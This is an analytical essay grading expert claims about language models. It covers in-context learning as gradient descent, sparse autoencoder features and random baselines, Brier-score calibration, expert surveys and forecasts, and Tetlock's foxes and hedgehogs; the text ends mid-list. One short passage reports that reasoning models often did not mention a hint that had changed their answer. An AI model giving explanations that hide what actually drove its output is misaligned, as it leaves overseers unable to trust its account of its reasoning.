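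Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the small networks had been trained on exactly the kind of problem they were tested on, while language models learn from ordinary text. Some set of weights can carry out gradient descent, but training on text may not produce such weights.

They also compared the proposed weights with those of Meta's LLaMA 7B. In a model of that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the proposed weight tables would be zero, while LLaMA's real tables have far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the tables need to match. Many tables without all those zeros give the same products.

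The order of the examples provides better evidence. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered the examples in its prompt. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not with variants that process examples one at a time, because their results also depend on order. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples also changed its predictions differently from putting them in the prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

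*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) added a baseline that was missing from the case that GPT models learn from a prompt by gradient descent. Untrained networks, which cannot learn from a prompt, scored about as high as trained ones on the measures of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent. The similarity was therefore poor evidence for the claim.

Roee Hendel and colleagues (2023) studied real models more directly. They copied an activation from a prompt with several examples of a task into a run without those examples. The model then did the task nearly as well as it had with the examples. So language models can condense examples into a representation of the task and use it, but the experiment doesn't show how they produce that representation.

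### Are a sparse autoencoder's features the model's own?

Sparse autoencoders raised the greatest hopes. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used them to split the activity of 512 units in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, some of which responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew. People found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Anthropic said the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

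The engineering work of extracting features from models went well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team fixed this feature at a high value, Claude described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature could influence the model's output. The team also reported that its collection was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

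Neither paper proved that the features were the units in which the model computes, and the training method gives a mathematical reason to doubt it. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for the total activity of its features. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). If every feature has length 1, the autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1) exactly from the two original features, with a total activity of 2, or from a single "red square" feature, with an activity of √2, about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty, so if red squares are common, training may favour it even though the model handles colour and shape separately.

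In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better when they used a model's original activations than when they used sparse autoencoder features, especially for unfamiliar kinds of request. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but decided to give them lower priority. The features may still be meaningful, because an autoencoder can find real features and still lose information that a probe needs.

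Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many cases, the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input words, so some features can respond to particular words even though the network has learned nothing. A high score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

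Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The team then turned to real activations and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had set the features' directions or patterns of activity at random:

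| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because even interventions did not tell trained features from random ones.

Some findings from such features still have value. For example, swapping Texas for California inside Claude produced the specific answer the researchers had predicted. As of 2026, features are a useful source of hypotheses, but each feature needs to be tested individually before anyone can say that the model uses it.

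### How the mistakes arose and who caught them

Researchers liked small models because they could understand them completely, but fully understanding a regression network does little to explain one trained on text. Even a result from a large model may not apply to a copy trained from a different random start. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says much research ignores this variation. She compares several training runs to see whether a structure and an ability consistently occur together.

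Saphra also gives an example of a visible structure that a network doesn't need. Networks that classify images often develop units that respond strongly to one category, such as cats, but when researchers prevented such units from forming, the networks performed better.

The missing baselines were often easier to run than the experiments they call into question. Examples include equal attention weights, an untrained network, random features, and the static word embeddings that later reproduced much of Llama 2's map of the world. Researchers may leave baselines out because an interpretable result already looks like a success. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a bad review seems so sensible that few people would think to check whether one that highlights "was" would work equally well.

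Other researchers in the field usually caught the errors quickly. Replies to claims about attention, factual memory and gradient descent all appeared within a year. Shared code helped, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thanked Jain and Wallace for releasing theirs. DeepMind's team published evidence against a method it had put much of its own effort into.

### Grades

The table leaves out claims made after 2024.

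| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention weights do not meaningfully explain outputs (Jain and Wallace, 2019) | Held in part | Raw weights are an unreliable guide, but they carry some information about which words matter, and researchers can learn to use them well. |
| The existence of alternative weights does not make attention useless as an explanation (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) | Held | The alternatives were less informative on three of four tasks, and later methods made good use of attention. |
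| MLPs in early to middle layers help recall facts at the end of the subject's name (Meng and colleagues, 2022) | Held | Other researchers found the same site in several kinds of model, though the exact layers vary. |
| Successful edits confirm where a model stores facts (Meng and colleagues, 2022) | Failed | Edits also work at layers where tracing does not locate the fact. |
| Small transformers trained on regression can learn from a prompt by gradient descent (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) | Held | Trained layers match the method almost perfectly, and a later proof supports the simplest case. |
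| Transformers trained to predict sequences learn from a prompt by gradient descent (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) | Held in part | It fits small regression networks, but the evidence from language models is weak or contrary. The authors offered it as a hypothesis. |
| Learning from a prompt in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning (Dai and colleagues, 2022) | Failed | Real models depend on the order of examples in a way that ordinary gradient descent does not, and untrained networks score about as high on the claimed similarity. |
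| Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than single units (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) | Held | People found them much clearer, although later tests show that this is weak evidence that a model uses them. |
| The main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models is engineering, not science (Anthropic, 2023) | Failed | Researchers scaled the method up, but the standard tests still cannot show whether its features are the model's own. |
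| Features from Claude 3 Sonnet can steer its output (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) | Held | Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed Claude's answers as expected. |

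## Were experts as confident as the evidence allowed?

A grade shows whether a claim was right, but not whether its author should have been so sure of it. Wrongly calling something probable is a smaller mistake than wrongly calling it certain. Forecasting researchers use the term "calibration" for the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true.

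### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to statement i, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

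Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same ten statements about what language models can do, and seven turn out to be true. Ana gives every statement a probability of 70%, while Ben gives every statement 99%. Their scores are

Ana: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
Ben: (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.99²) / 10 ≈ 0.29.

Ana and Ben both leaned towards "true" on all ten statements and were right about the same seven, but Ben did worse than someone who always said 50%. Nearly all of Ben's penalty comes from the three mistakes. Caution doesn't always improve a Brier score. If nine statements had been true, Ben would have beaten Ana, with about 0.10 to Ana's 0.13. Good calibration isn't enough for a very good score either. Ana's 70% was exactly right on average, but a forecaster who could tell which statements were true, and gave those 90% and the others 10%, would have scored 0.01.

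Almost none of the 55 claims graded in the previous sections came with a probability, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. Machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions, as the blog Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023. When an expert writes that a model "cannot" do something, the word may mean the expert is 99% sure, or it may just be emphasis. The evidence about calibration is therefore indirect, and comes from surveys, forecasts about related questions, and the wording of experts' claims.

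### What researchers believed in 2022

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, analysed answers from 327 researchers who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

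One statement was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. Overall agreement was 67% when the statement was about a model also trained on other kinds of data, such as images.

The even split depends partly on who answered. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. A rough calculation suggests that about 46% would have agreed if 35% of the respondents had been American.

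The statement is also easy to accept because it requires only that *some* model *could* understand language in *some* sense. A researcher could agree and still believe that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it, so two people could give opposite answers while agreeing about everything a model does.

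A split of 51 to 49 shows that the field had no consensus, so a writer who presented either answer as settled was not reporting expert opinion. Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, had evidently not convinced the field as a whole. The split doesn't show how sure individual experts were, since it could come from two camps that were certain or from many people who were barely decided.

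Only 36% of respondents agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Yet such tests supplied most of the evidence about large models in 2022, so many respondents must have based their opinion about understanding on something else, such as a theory of meaning. Opinions on separate questions also tended to be correlated, which means that mistakes probably were too. Respondents who thought that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) (a correlation of 0.42), and less likely to think that solving the field's problems would require explicit linguistic structure (−0.38).

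In the survey's most surprising result, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree that larger versions of existing techniques could solve any important practical problem in the field, but only 17% agreed. The question was about what models will be useful for, given any resources that might exist this century, and not about their inner workings. But the gap may help explain why some sceptics wrote so forcefully. They may have thought that about half of their field held the view they were arguing against.

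Michael and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were in these guesses about their colleagues' opinions. The "completely confident" had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, and the "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5 points. However, only about 16 people, 5% of the sample, were "completely confident", and their error differed significantly only from that of the "slightly confident". The guesses also tested knowledge of colleagues' opinions rather than of language models.

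### Later surveys

Between November 2024 and January 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers from several fields what existing systems lacked (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). Of the respondents, 59% said reasoning and 58% said planning. They only ticked boxes, so the results don't show whether they thought models never plan or plan badly, or how sure they were.

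More respondents called reasoning important to intelligence (83%) than said that models lacked it. The same was true of most other abilities, and Højer and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers hesitate to say definitively what current systems cannot do. That reading is generous, because respondents could simply have thought that models reason. About a third said that models lacked understanding, which Højer's team saw as a change from the even split in a 2022 survey. But that survey asked what some future model could do, so the two results are hard to compare.

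A survey from October 2023 came closer to what a study of calibration needs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. By this they meant that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Respondents chose among bands of probability:

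| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10% to 40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60% to 90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

Anyone will be able to score these answers in 2028. Evidence so far favours the pessimistic majority, since models trained to reason at length often didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer. If researchers had asked experts questions in this form about world models or planning in 2020, we could now measure their calibration directly.

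### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Experts have put numbers on their predictions about AI's abilities more often than on their beliefs about its inner workings. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would manage each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for a high school class. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts, the same as Ana's and a little better than always saying 50%.

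The experts' timing was about right overall. By Levermore's count, they had expected nine of the tasks to be done by early 2023, and ten were. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. But they scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% would have, and the score depends on judgements about when a machine had accomplished a task.

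The researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 did much worse, as Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Machines completed nine of the tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. Eight of those nine dates fell outside the range the experts had been 90% sure of. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, could do five of the tasks, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that a machine would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although one had beaten a former champion in 2019.

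The experts of 2016 may therefore have been partly lucky. Alexander suspects that people asked such questions choose a number of years that sounds sensible, whatever the date, so a task that seems moderately hard would get five to ten years in both 2016 and 2022. The wording also had a large effect. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation.

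Forecasters also tended to underestimate test scores, at least until recently. In a 2021 contest, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted scores for the following June. Planned Obsolescence reports their results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how 421 people, mostly early in their careers, did on forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Test | Forecast | Best result |
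|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), June 2022 | about 13% | 50% |
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU), June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming faults (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security competitions (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The superforecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected an even lower score. A year later he made new forecasts for both tests, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges. This suggests that experts can become better calibrated when they write down numerical forecasts and check them against the results.

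In a larger tournament in 2022, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI later made on four measures, and superforecasters gave 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores on that question alone would be about 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

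Experts and superforecasters have also predicted the length of task that AI models will be able to complete 80% of the time in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length by how long the task takes a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026. That was already within the range of the median predictions for 2026, with more than seven months left.

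### Why this skill need not carry over

Someone forecasting test scores can extend the trend in past scores. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that did this. There is no such trend to extend when predicting whether a model represents the table that a cup stands on. Test scores also arrive on a known date and most people accept them, but it may be years before there is a suitable method for testing a claim about a representation, and the answer may then depend on what counts as a representation.

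Predicting what a model will do doesn't require knowing how it does it. The small networks that add numbers by the Clock and Pizza methods learn the same task, so even a perfect forecast of their scores would not have shown which method each one used. This is also true of the strongest models. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics at the first attempt. Someone could have predicted the solution to the day and still been wrong about how the model did it. Two months later, Quanta Magazine still described the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

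Skill may not carry over even from one kind of forecast to another. In the tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with participants' views about risks over the rest of the century, so the early results couldn't show whose long-term views to trust.

Some claims about the nature of language models contain a forecast about their abilities. Examples are LeCun's claim that no text-only model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, and the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. The record of capability forecasts is relevant to such claims, and it suggests that in 2021 and 2022 even well-informed people expected too little of models and should have been less sure about what they would never do.

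### "Cannot", "probably" and plain statements

The wording of the 55 graded claims is another rough guide to the experts' confidence. In the comparison below, a claim is absolute if its author called something impossible or necessary, or ruled out every alternative, with words such as "cannot", "no way to", "requires", "only" or "nothing more". A claim is hedged if its author limited it with a word such as "probably", "sometimes", "can" or "decent", called it a hypothesis or conjecture, or pointed out a doubtful assumption behind it. The rest are plain statements, mostly reports of experimental results.

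| Wording | Claims | Held | Held in part | Failed | Not testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 15 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Hedged | 17 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain | 23 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The two absolute claims that held are both mathematical theorems, one about recovering meaning from assertions and one about what a transformer can compute in a single pass. None of the other thirteen held in full. They are:

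- Bender and Koller's two claims about systems trained on form
- the "stochastic parrots" passage
- Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 learns correlations and nothing more
- Chomsky's claim about impossible languages
- LeCun's claims about objects on tables and about unfamiliar plans
- Kambhampati's claims that models cannot plan or check their plans
- the Bubeck team's explanation of GPT-4's failures
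- Nikankin's claim that models do arithmetic without an algorithm
- Wei's claim that written steps help only very large models
- Sutskever and Hinton's claim that good prediction requires understanding

To see what these results would mean for calibration, suppose that "cannot" and similar words stood for 95%. Twelve of the thirteen claims are testable. Even if every partial verdict counts as a success, their Brier score would be

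(6 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95²) / 12 ≈ 0.45,

which is much worse than always saying 50%. If the hedged claims stood for 70%, the same method would give

(13 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 16 ≈ 0.17.

If partial verdicts count as failures instead, the scores are 0.90 and 0.24. These probabilities are invented, but the absolute claims would score well only if their wording meant a probability near 50%, and few readers would take "cannot" that way.

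The sample is far too small and uneven for firm conclusions. A single claim changes a group's success rate by four to seven percentage points. The claims are also not independent, since Kambhampati and his colleagues made five and LeCun made three. The same judge graded the claims and then sorted them by wording, knowing the grades, and some decisions could have gone the other way. For example, the claim by Mirzadeh's team that models are not capable of logical reasoning counts as hedged because the team offered it as a hypothesis. Counting it as absolute instead would give the absolute group seven failures and the hedged group two.

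Hedged claims are also easier to get right. A few good examples are enough to support "models sometimes combine two facts", while a single good counterexample refutes "no language model can plan". A word like "sometimes" makes a claim weaker without making its author any less sure of it, so a high success rate for such claims is partly due to how little they assert. Finally, eleven of the thirteen unproved absolute claims deny that models have some ability or structure. Because models kept improving, these denials were more likely to prove wrong than equally bold claims that models did have an ability or structure.

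### How much the evidence could support

Whether an author was too confident also depends on what was known at the time, which can be judged without knowing how the claim turned out. Of the thirteen unproved absolute claims, only Nikankin's rested on an examination of activations. The other twelve, from enthusiasts such as Sutskever and Hinton as well as from sceptics, rested on models' outputs or on general arguments.

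Marcus and Davis on GPT-3, the Bubeck team on GPT-4, and Kambhampati's group on planning each made a modest claim and a sweeping one from much the same evidence. Their tests supported conclusions about how the models they tried behaved, but not about why those models failed or about language models in general. The modest claims held, while the sweeping ones failed or held only in part.

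## Which kinds of expert were most reliable?

The same team could be right in one claim and wrong in the next, so comparing experts requires looking at what they claimed as well as who they were. The table below assigns each of the 55 graded claims to one row, based on the kind of work behind it. For example, Anthropic's claims about sparse autoencoders count as interpretability research, not company research. A few teams, such as Dziri's and Vafa's, tested models' behaviour but belong to none of the seven groups introduced at the start, so they have their own row. The pioneers are Hinton, LeCun, Sutskever and Ng.

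A sceptical claim is that models lack an ability or internal structure, or have it only to a limited extent, and an affirmative claim is that they have one. The remaining claims are about research methods or the details of a mechanism, such as whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly.

| Claims by | Sceptical / affirmative / neither | Held | Held in part | Failed | Not testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
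| Linguists | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cognitive scientists | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine-learning pioneers | 3 / 4 / 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Company researchers | 5 / 1 / 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Theorists | 1 / 0 / 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning researchers | 4 / 0 / 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Others who tested behaviour | 4 / 1 / 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability researchers | 2 / 8 / 12 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
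| **All sceptical claims** | 25 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| **All affirmative claims** | 15 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **All other claims** | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Nine sceptical claims failed and no affirmative ones did, but this doesn't show that enthusiasts were better judges. More than half of the affirmative claims came from interpretability researchers describing models they had examined. The best-known enthusiasts, Hinton, Sutskever and Ng, made four claims between them, and none held in full. Two were too vague to fail, whereas a claim that models simply cannot do something is easy to refute. The count also depends on how the claims were classified, because one affirmative claim would have failed if the three about gradient descent inside a prompt had counted as affirmative.

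### What each group got right and wrong

Linguists correctly distinguished producing text from meaning something by it, but they treated a fact about the training data as a limit on what a network could learn. Cognitive scientists were good at finding models' failures but less good at explaining them. Planning researchers described the models of their day accurately but mistook those models' limits for limits of language models in general. Company researchers made a similar mistake when they went from reporting test results to explaining them.

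The pioneers reasoned from principles about what text contains or what prediction requires. Most of these principles had some truth in them, but the pioneers applied them too widely. Theorists were the only group whose claims all held up, and they made only two, both theorems about idealised learners and networks.

Interpretability researchers were usually right about what they had measured. Their four failed claims went beyond their measurements. These claims were about what form a representation had to take, where a model stores a fact, how a model learns from a prompt, and what kind of work remained.

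### Does it help to look inside?

Thirteen of the 22 claims by interpretability researchers held up in full (59%), compared with 11 of the 30 testable claims by everyone else (37%). Being close to the evidence therefore seems to help, though early access to a model, which Bubeck's team had to GPT-4, is not the same as access to its inner workings.

Knowledge of a subject helps forecasters only up to a point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists expected more AI progress than superforecasters did, and were closer to the truth. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, specialists answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

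The interpretability researchers may have been more reliable because they often used causal tests. For 13 of their 22 claims, the main evidence came from changing a model's activations, attention, weights or training and observing the effect. Nine of those 13 claims held, compared with four of the other nine. This is weak evidence, because downgrading three of the nine successes would remove the gap. It is also partly circular, because the ladder of evidence used for grading favours claims with causal support.

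A causal test also supports only the claim that it tests, as the dispute over editing facts in GPT-2 XL showed.

### Narrow claims

Fourteen of the 55 claims are about a named model or networks that the authors trained for their study. Ten of these held (71%), compared with 14 of the 38 testable claims about language models or methods in general (37%). The four that fell short were all interpretations of what the researchers had seen, such as the claim that GPT-3 learns correlations "and nothing more".

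The best evidence for narrowness comes from comparing claims by the same people. Nine teams made at least one claim that held in full and at least one that did not:

- Marcus and Davis on GPT-3
- Li's team on Othello-GPT
- Gurnee and Tegmark on Llama 2
- Wei's team on written steps
- Bubeck's team on GPT-4
- Kambhampati's group on planning
- Meng's team on factual memory
- von Oswald's team on learning from a prompt
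- Anthropic's team on sparse autoencoders

In every case, the claims that held up were closer to what the team had measured than those that failed. Expertise and employer can't explain the difference, because both were the same for all of a team's claims. Modest claims are easier to get right, but a reader can still learn more from comparing a claim with the experiment behind it than from looking up the author's profession.

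### Money and reputation

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic benefit when people think highly of the language models they sell. Their teams made seven of the graded claims, of which four held, two held in part and one failed. Bender, Marcus, Chomsky and Kambhampati are known as critics of language models, so their reputations are at stake. They and their co-authors made 11 claims, of which three held, three held in part, four failed and one was not testable.

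The companies were more reliable, but mainly because more of their claims reported experimental results. The claims that held up, whether from companies or others, were of this kind. Microsoft's two claims also went against its commercial interest, since they described GPT-4's failures. They came from a paper better known for suggesting that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence.

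All three of LeCun's claims failed. He now runs a company that is building an alternative to language models, but when he made the claims he worked for Meta, which was developing language models. His commitment to a rival approach may have influenced him, although his employer had an interest in language models succeeding.

Experts' opinions about language models can also lead them to join the companies that build them. In 2025, Quanta Magazine published an oral history in which 19 current and former language researchers described how large models had changed their field. One of them, Sam Bowman, became convinced as a professor that larger models would keep improving, and now works at Anthropic. Another, Tal Linzen, complained that people with a stake in a very valuable company were taking part in what was supposed to be a scientific conversation. Linzen works at both New York University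 and Google, which illustrates how hard it is to find experts with no connection to the industry.

Pressure can also come from colleagues. Yejin Choi, who worked with Dziri on the multiplication study, recalled emotional reactions to its negative results, "almost as if I'd hurt their baby". Choi did not want to become known only for showing what models can't do and has since moved on to other problems.

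### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert judgement, which covered politics and economics. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on these subjects, and over about two decades he compared their forecasts with what happened. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or increasing its strength at the next election, and the experts rated how likely each was (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) puts the total at 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts give about 28,000, probably because they count the three ratings for a question as one prediction.

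The experts did little better than someone who called all three outcomes equally likely. They were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

Qualifications and political ideology made no real difference to accuracy, but thinking style did. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists their scores on a scale where the average expert gets 0 and higher is better:

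| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | −0.010 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's past | 0.035 |
| Elaborate statistical models | 0.070 |

Hedgehogs did even worse in their own field than outside it, and better-known experts were slightly less accurate. Even the foxes were less accurate than simple extrapolation. But in a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock credited hedgehogs with some of the most far-fetched predictions that came true, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, though they also made many that didn't. Collins adds that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes partly cancelled out.

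A later study, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), found less difference between the two styles. It analysed 743 people's forecasts of 199 political and economic events. Participants rated themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog, and their ratings did not significantly predict their accuracy. Scores on a questionnaire about openness to opposing evidence did, but the correlation was only 0.10. Accuracy correlated more strongly with political knowledge (about 0.2) and working in a team (0.30). One self-rating is a crude measure of thinking style, so the study weakens Tetlock's finding but does not refute it.

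Nobody has measured the thinking styles of the experts on language models, but some of their claims resemble those of hedgehogs. Twelve apply one big idea to language models in general:

- three by Bender and her co-authors about form without meaning
- three by Kambhampati's group about retrieval in place of planning
- three by LeCun about the limits of text and of writing one token at a time
- two by Hinton, one of them shared with Sutskever, about prediction and understanding
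- one by Chomsky and his co-authors about possible languages

None of the twelve claims held in full. Four held in part, six failed and two were not testable. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) also write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that hedgehogs were much more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible". The claims about language models that used absolute wording also tended to do poorly.

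The resemblance has limits. Kambhampati's group also made two careful claims that held, so the style is a feature of the claim at least as much as of the person. Tetlock chose the questions and recorded every answer, while the experts on language models chose what to claim, and anyone who privately thought "maybe" left no claim to grade. Tetlock also says that journalists prefer confident experts. If they do, a sample of prominent claims will contain a larger share of hedgehogs than the field does.

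### Who changed their mind

Tetlock's foxes were also better at changing their minds. According to Collins, when an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds implied, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%.

In Quanta's oral history, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, described changing his mind about GPT-3. He gave it logic questions in his office, expecting its failures to show that it had only memorised its answers. After several attempts he had to admit to his research group that it was "much more than a party trick". Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on problems from his former students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month.

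Others only partly changed their minds. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of language, but he hadn't realised what it could do with enough training data. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, read the statements about rapid AI progress in the 2022 survey of his field and thought their supporters sounded like "nutcases". He dismissed them until ChatGPT came out.

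These researchers were persuaded mostly by the models' output, not by evidence of how the models worked. Bowman had noticed the trend earlier because he checked the results that teams submitted to a leaderboard and saw that simple old ideas worked better as the models grew.

Bender and Anna Rogers did not change their minds. Bender calls the shift to chatbots "a dead end", and Rogers does not think the models have solved language. Both views are partly about what the field should study, so better output from a chatbot does not necessarily count against them. Julie Kallini, who later led the experiments on impossible languages, was an undergraduate during the dispute. Researchers she admired were on opposite sides, and she did not know which side to join.

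### How fields differed in 2025

In the survey by Højer and colleagues, researchers in different fields still disagreed widely about whether current systems based on language models were intelligent. Only 29% of the 303 respondents, who worked in areas including language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, considered them intelligent. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with about 86% saying the systems were not intelligent, compared with 73% of those who gave their field as AI. In cognitive science, about 45% said the systems were intelligent. Students were also more likely to call them intelligent than senior researchers were, at about 56% compared with about 23%.

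Different definitions of intelligence don't seem to explain the split between fields. Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between fields in the criteria people chose for intelligence, and most respondents in every field chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. They disagreed about whether the models met the criteria. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were more likely to call the models intelligent, while those who studied technology's effects on society were more likely to strongly reject the idea. The survey can't show whether respondents' goals shaped their opinions or the reverse.

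The survey also cannot show which field was right. Of its respondents, 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. The linguists' poor results in the table come from only four claims by a handful of people, too few to link those results to the computational linguists' scepticism.

### Obstacles to a ranking

Several groups have very few claims in the sample. Only three came from cognitive scientists, so one different grade would change their success rate by 33 percentage points. Fame also influenced which claims entered the sample. This probably favoured bold claims from the pioneers more than bold claims from interpretability researchers, whose papers attract attention for their results.

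The groups also overlap. Moving Anthropic's three claims about sparse autoencoders to the company row would raise the company researchers' success rate from 29% to 40% and lower the interpretability researchers' rate from 59% to 58%.

The people who made a claim often designed the test for it too. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts that GPT-3 failed, and Kambhampati's group created PlanBench. Interpretability researchers mostly check one another's work with similar tools, so a flaw in a common tool could make many of their claims look better than they are. This danger is real, since random baselines have matched trained sparse autoencoders. Leaving out claims that nobody can test also distorts the comparison, because experts then face no penalty for being vague.

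### If the disputed grades are wrong

Five plausible changes would nearly erase the interpretability researchers' lead:

- Karvonen's claim about chess models drops to "held in part", because the 2026 tests found little causal role for the board in similar models.
- Bricken's claim about interpretable features drops to "held in part", because features from random networks score almost as well.
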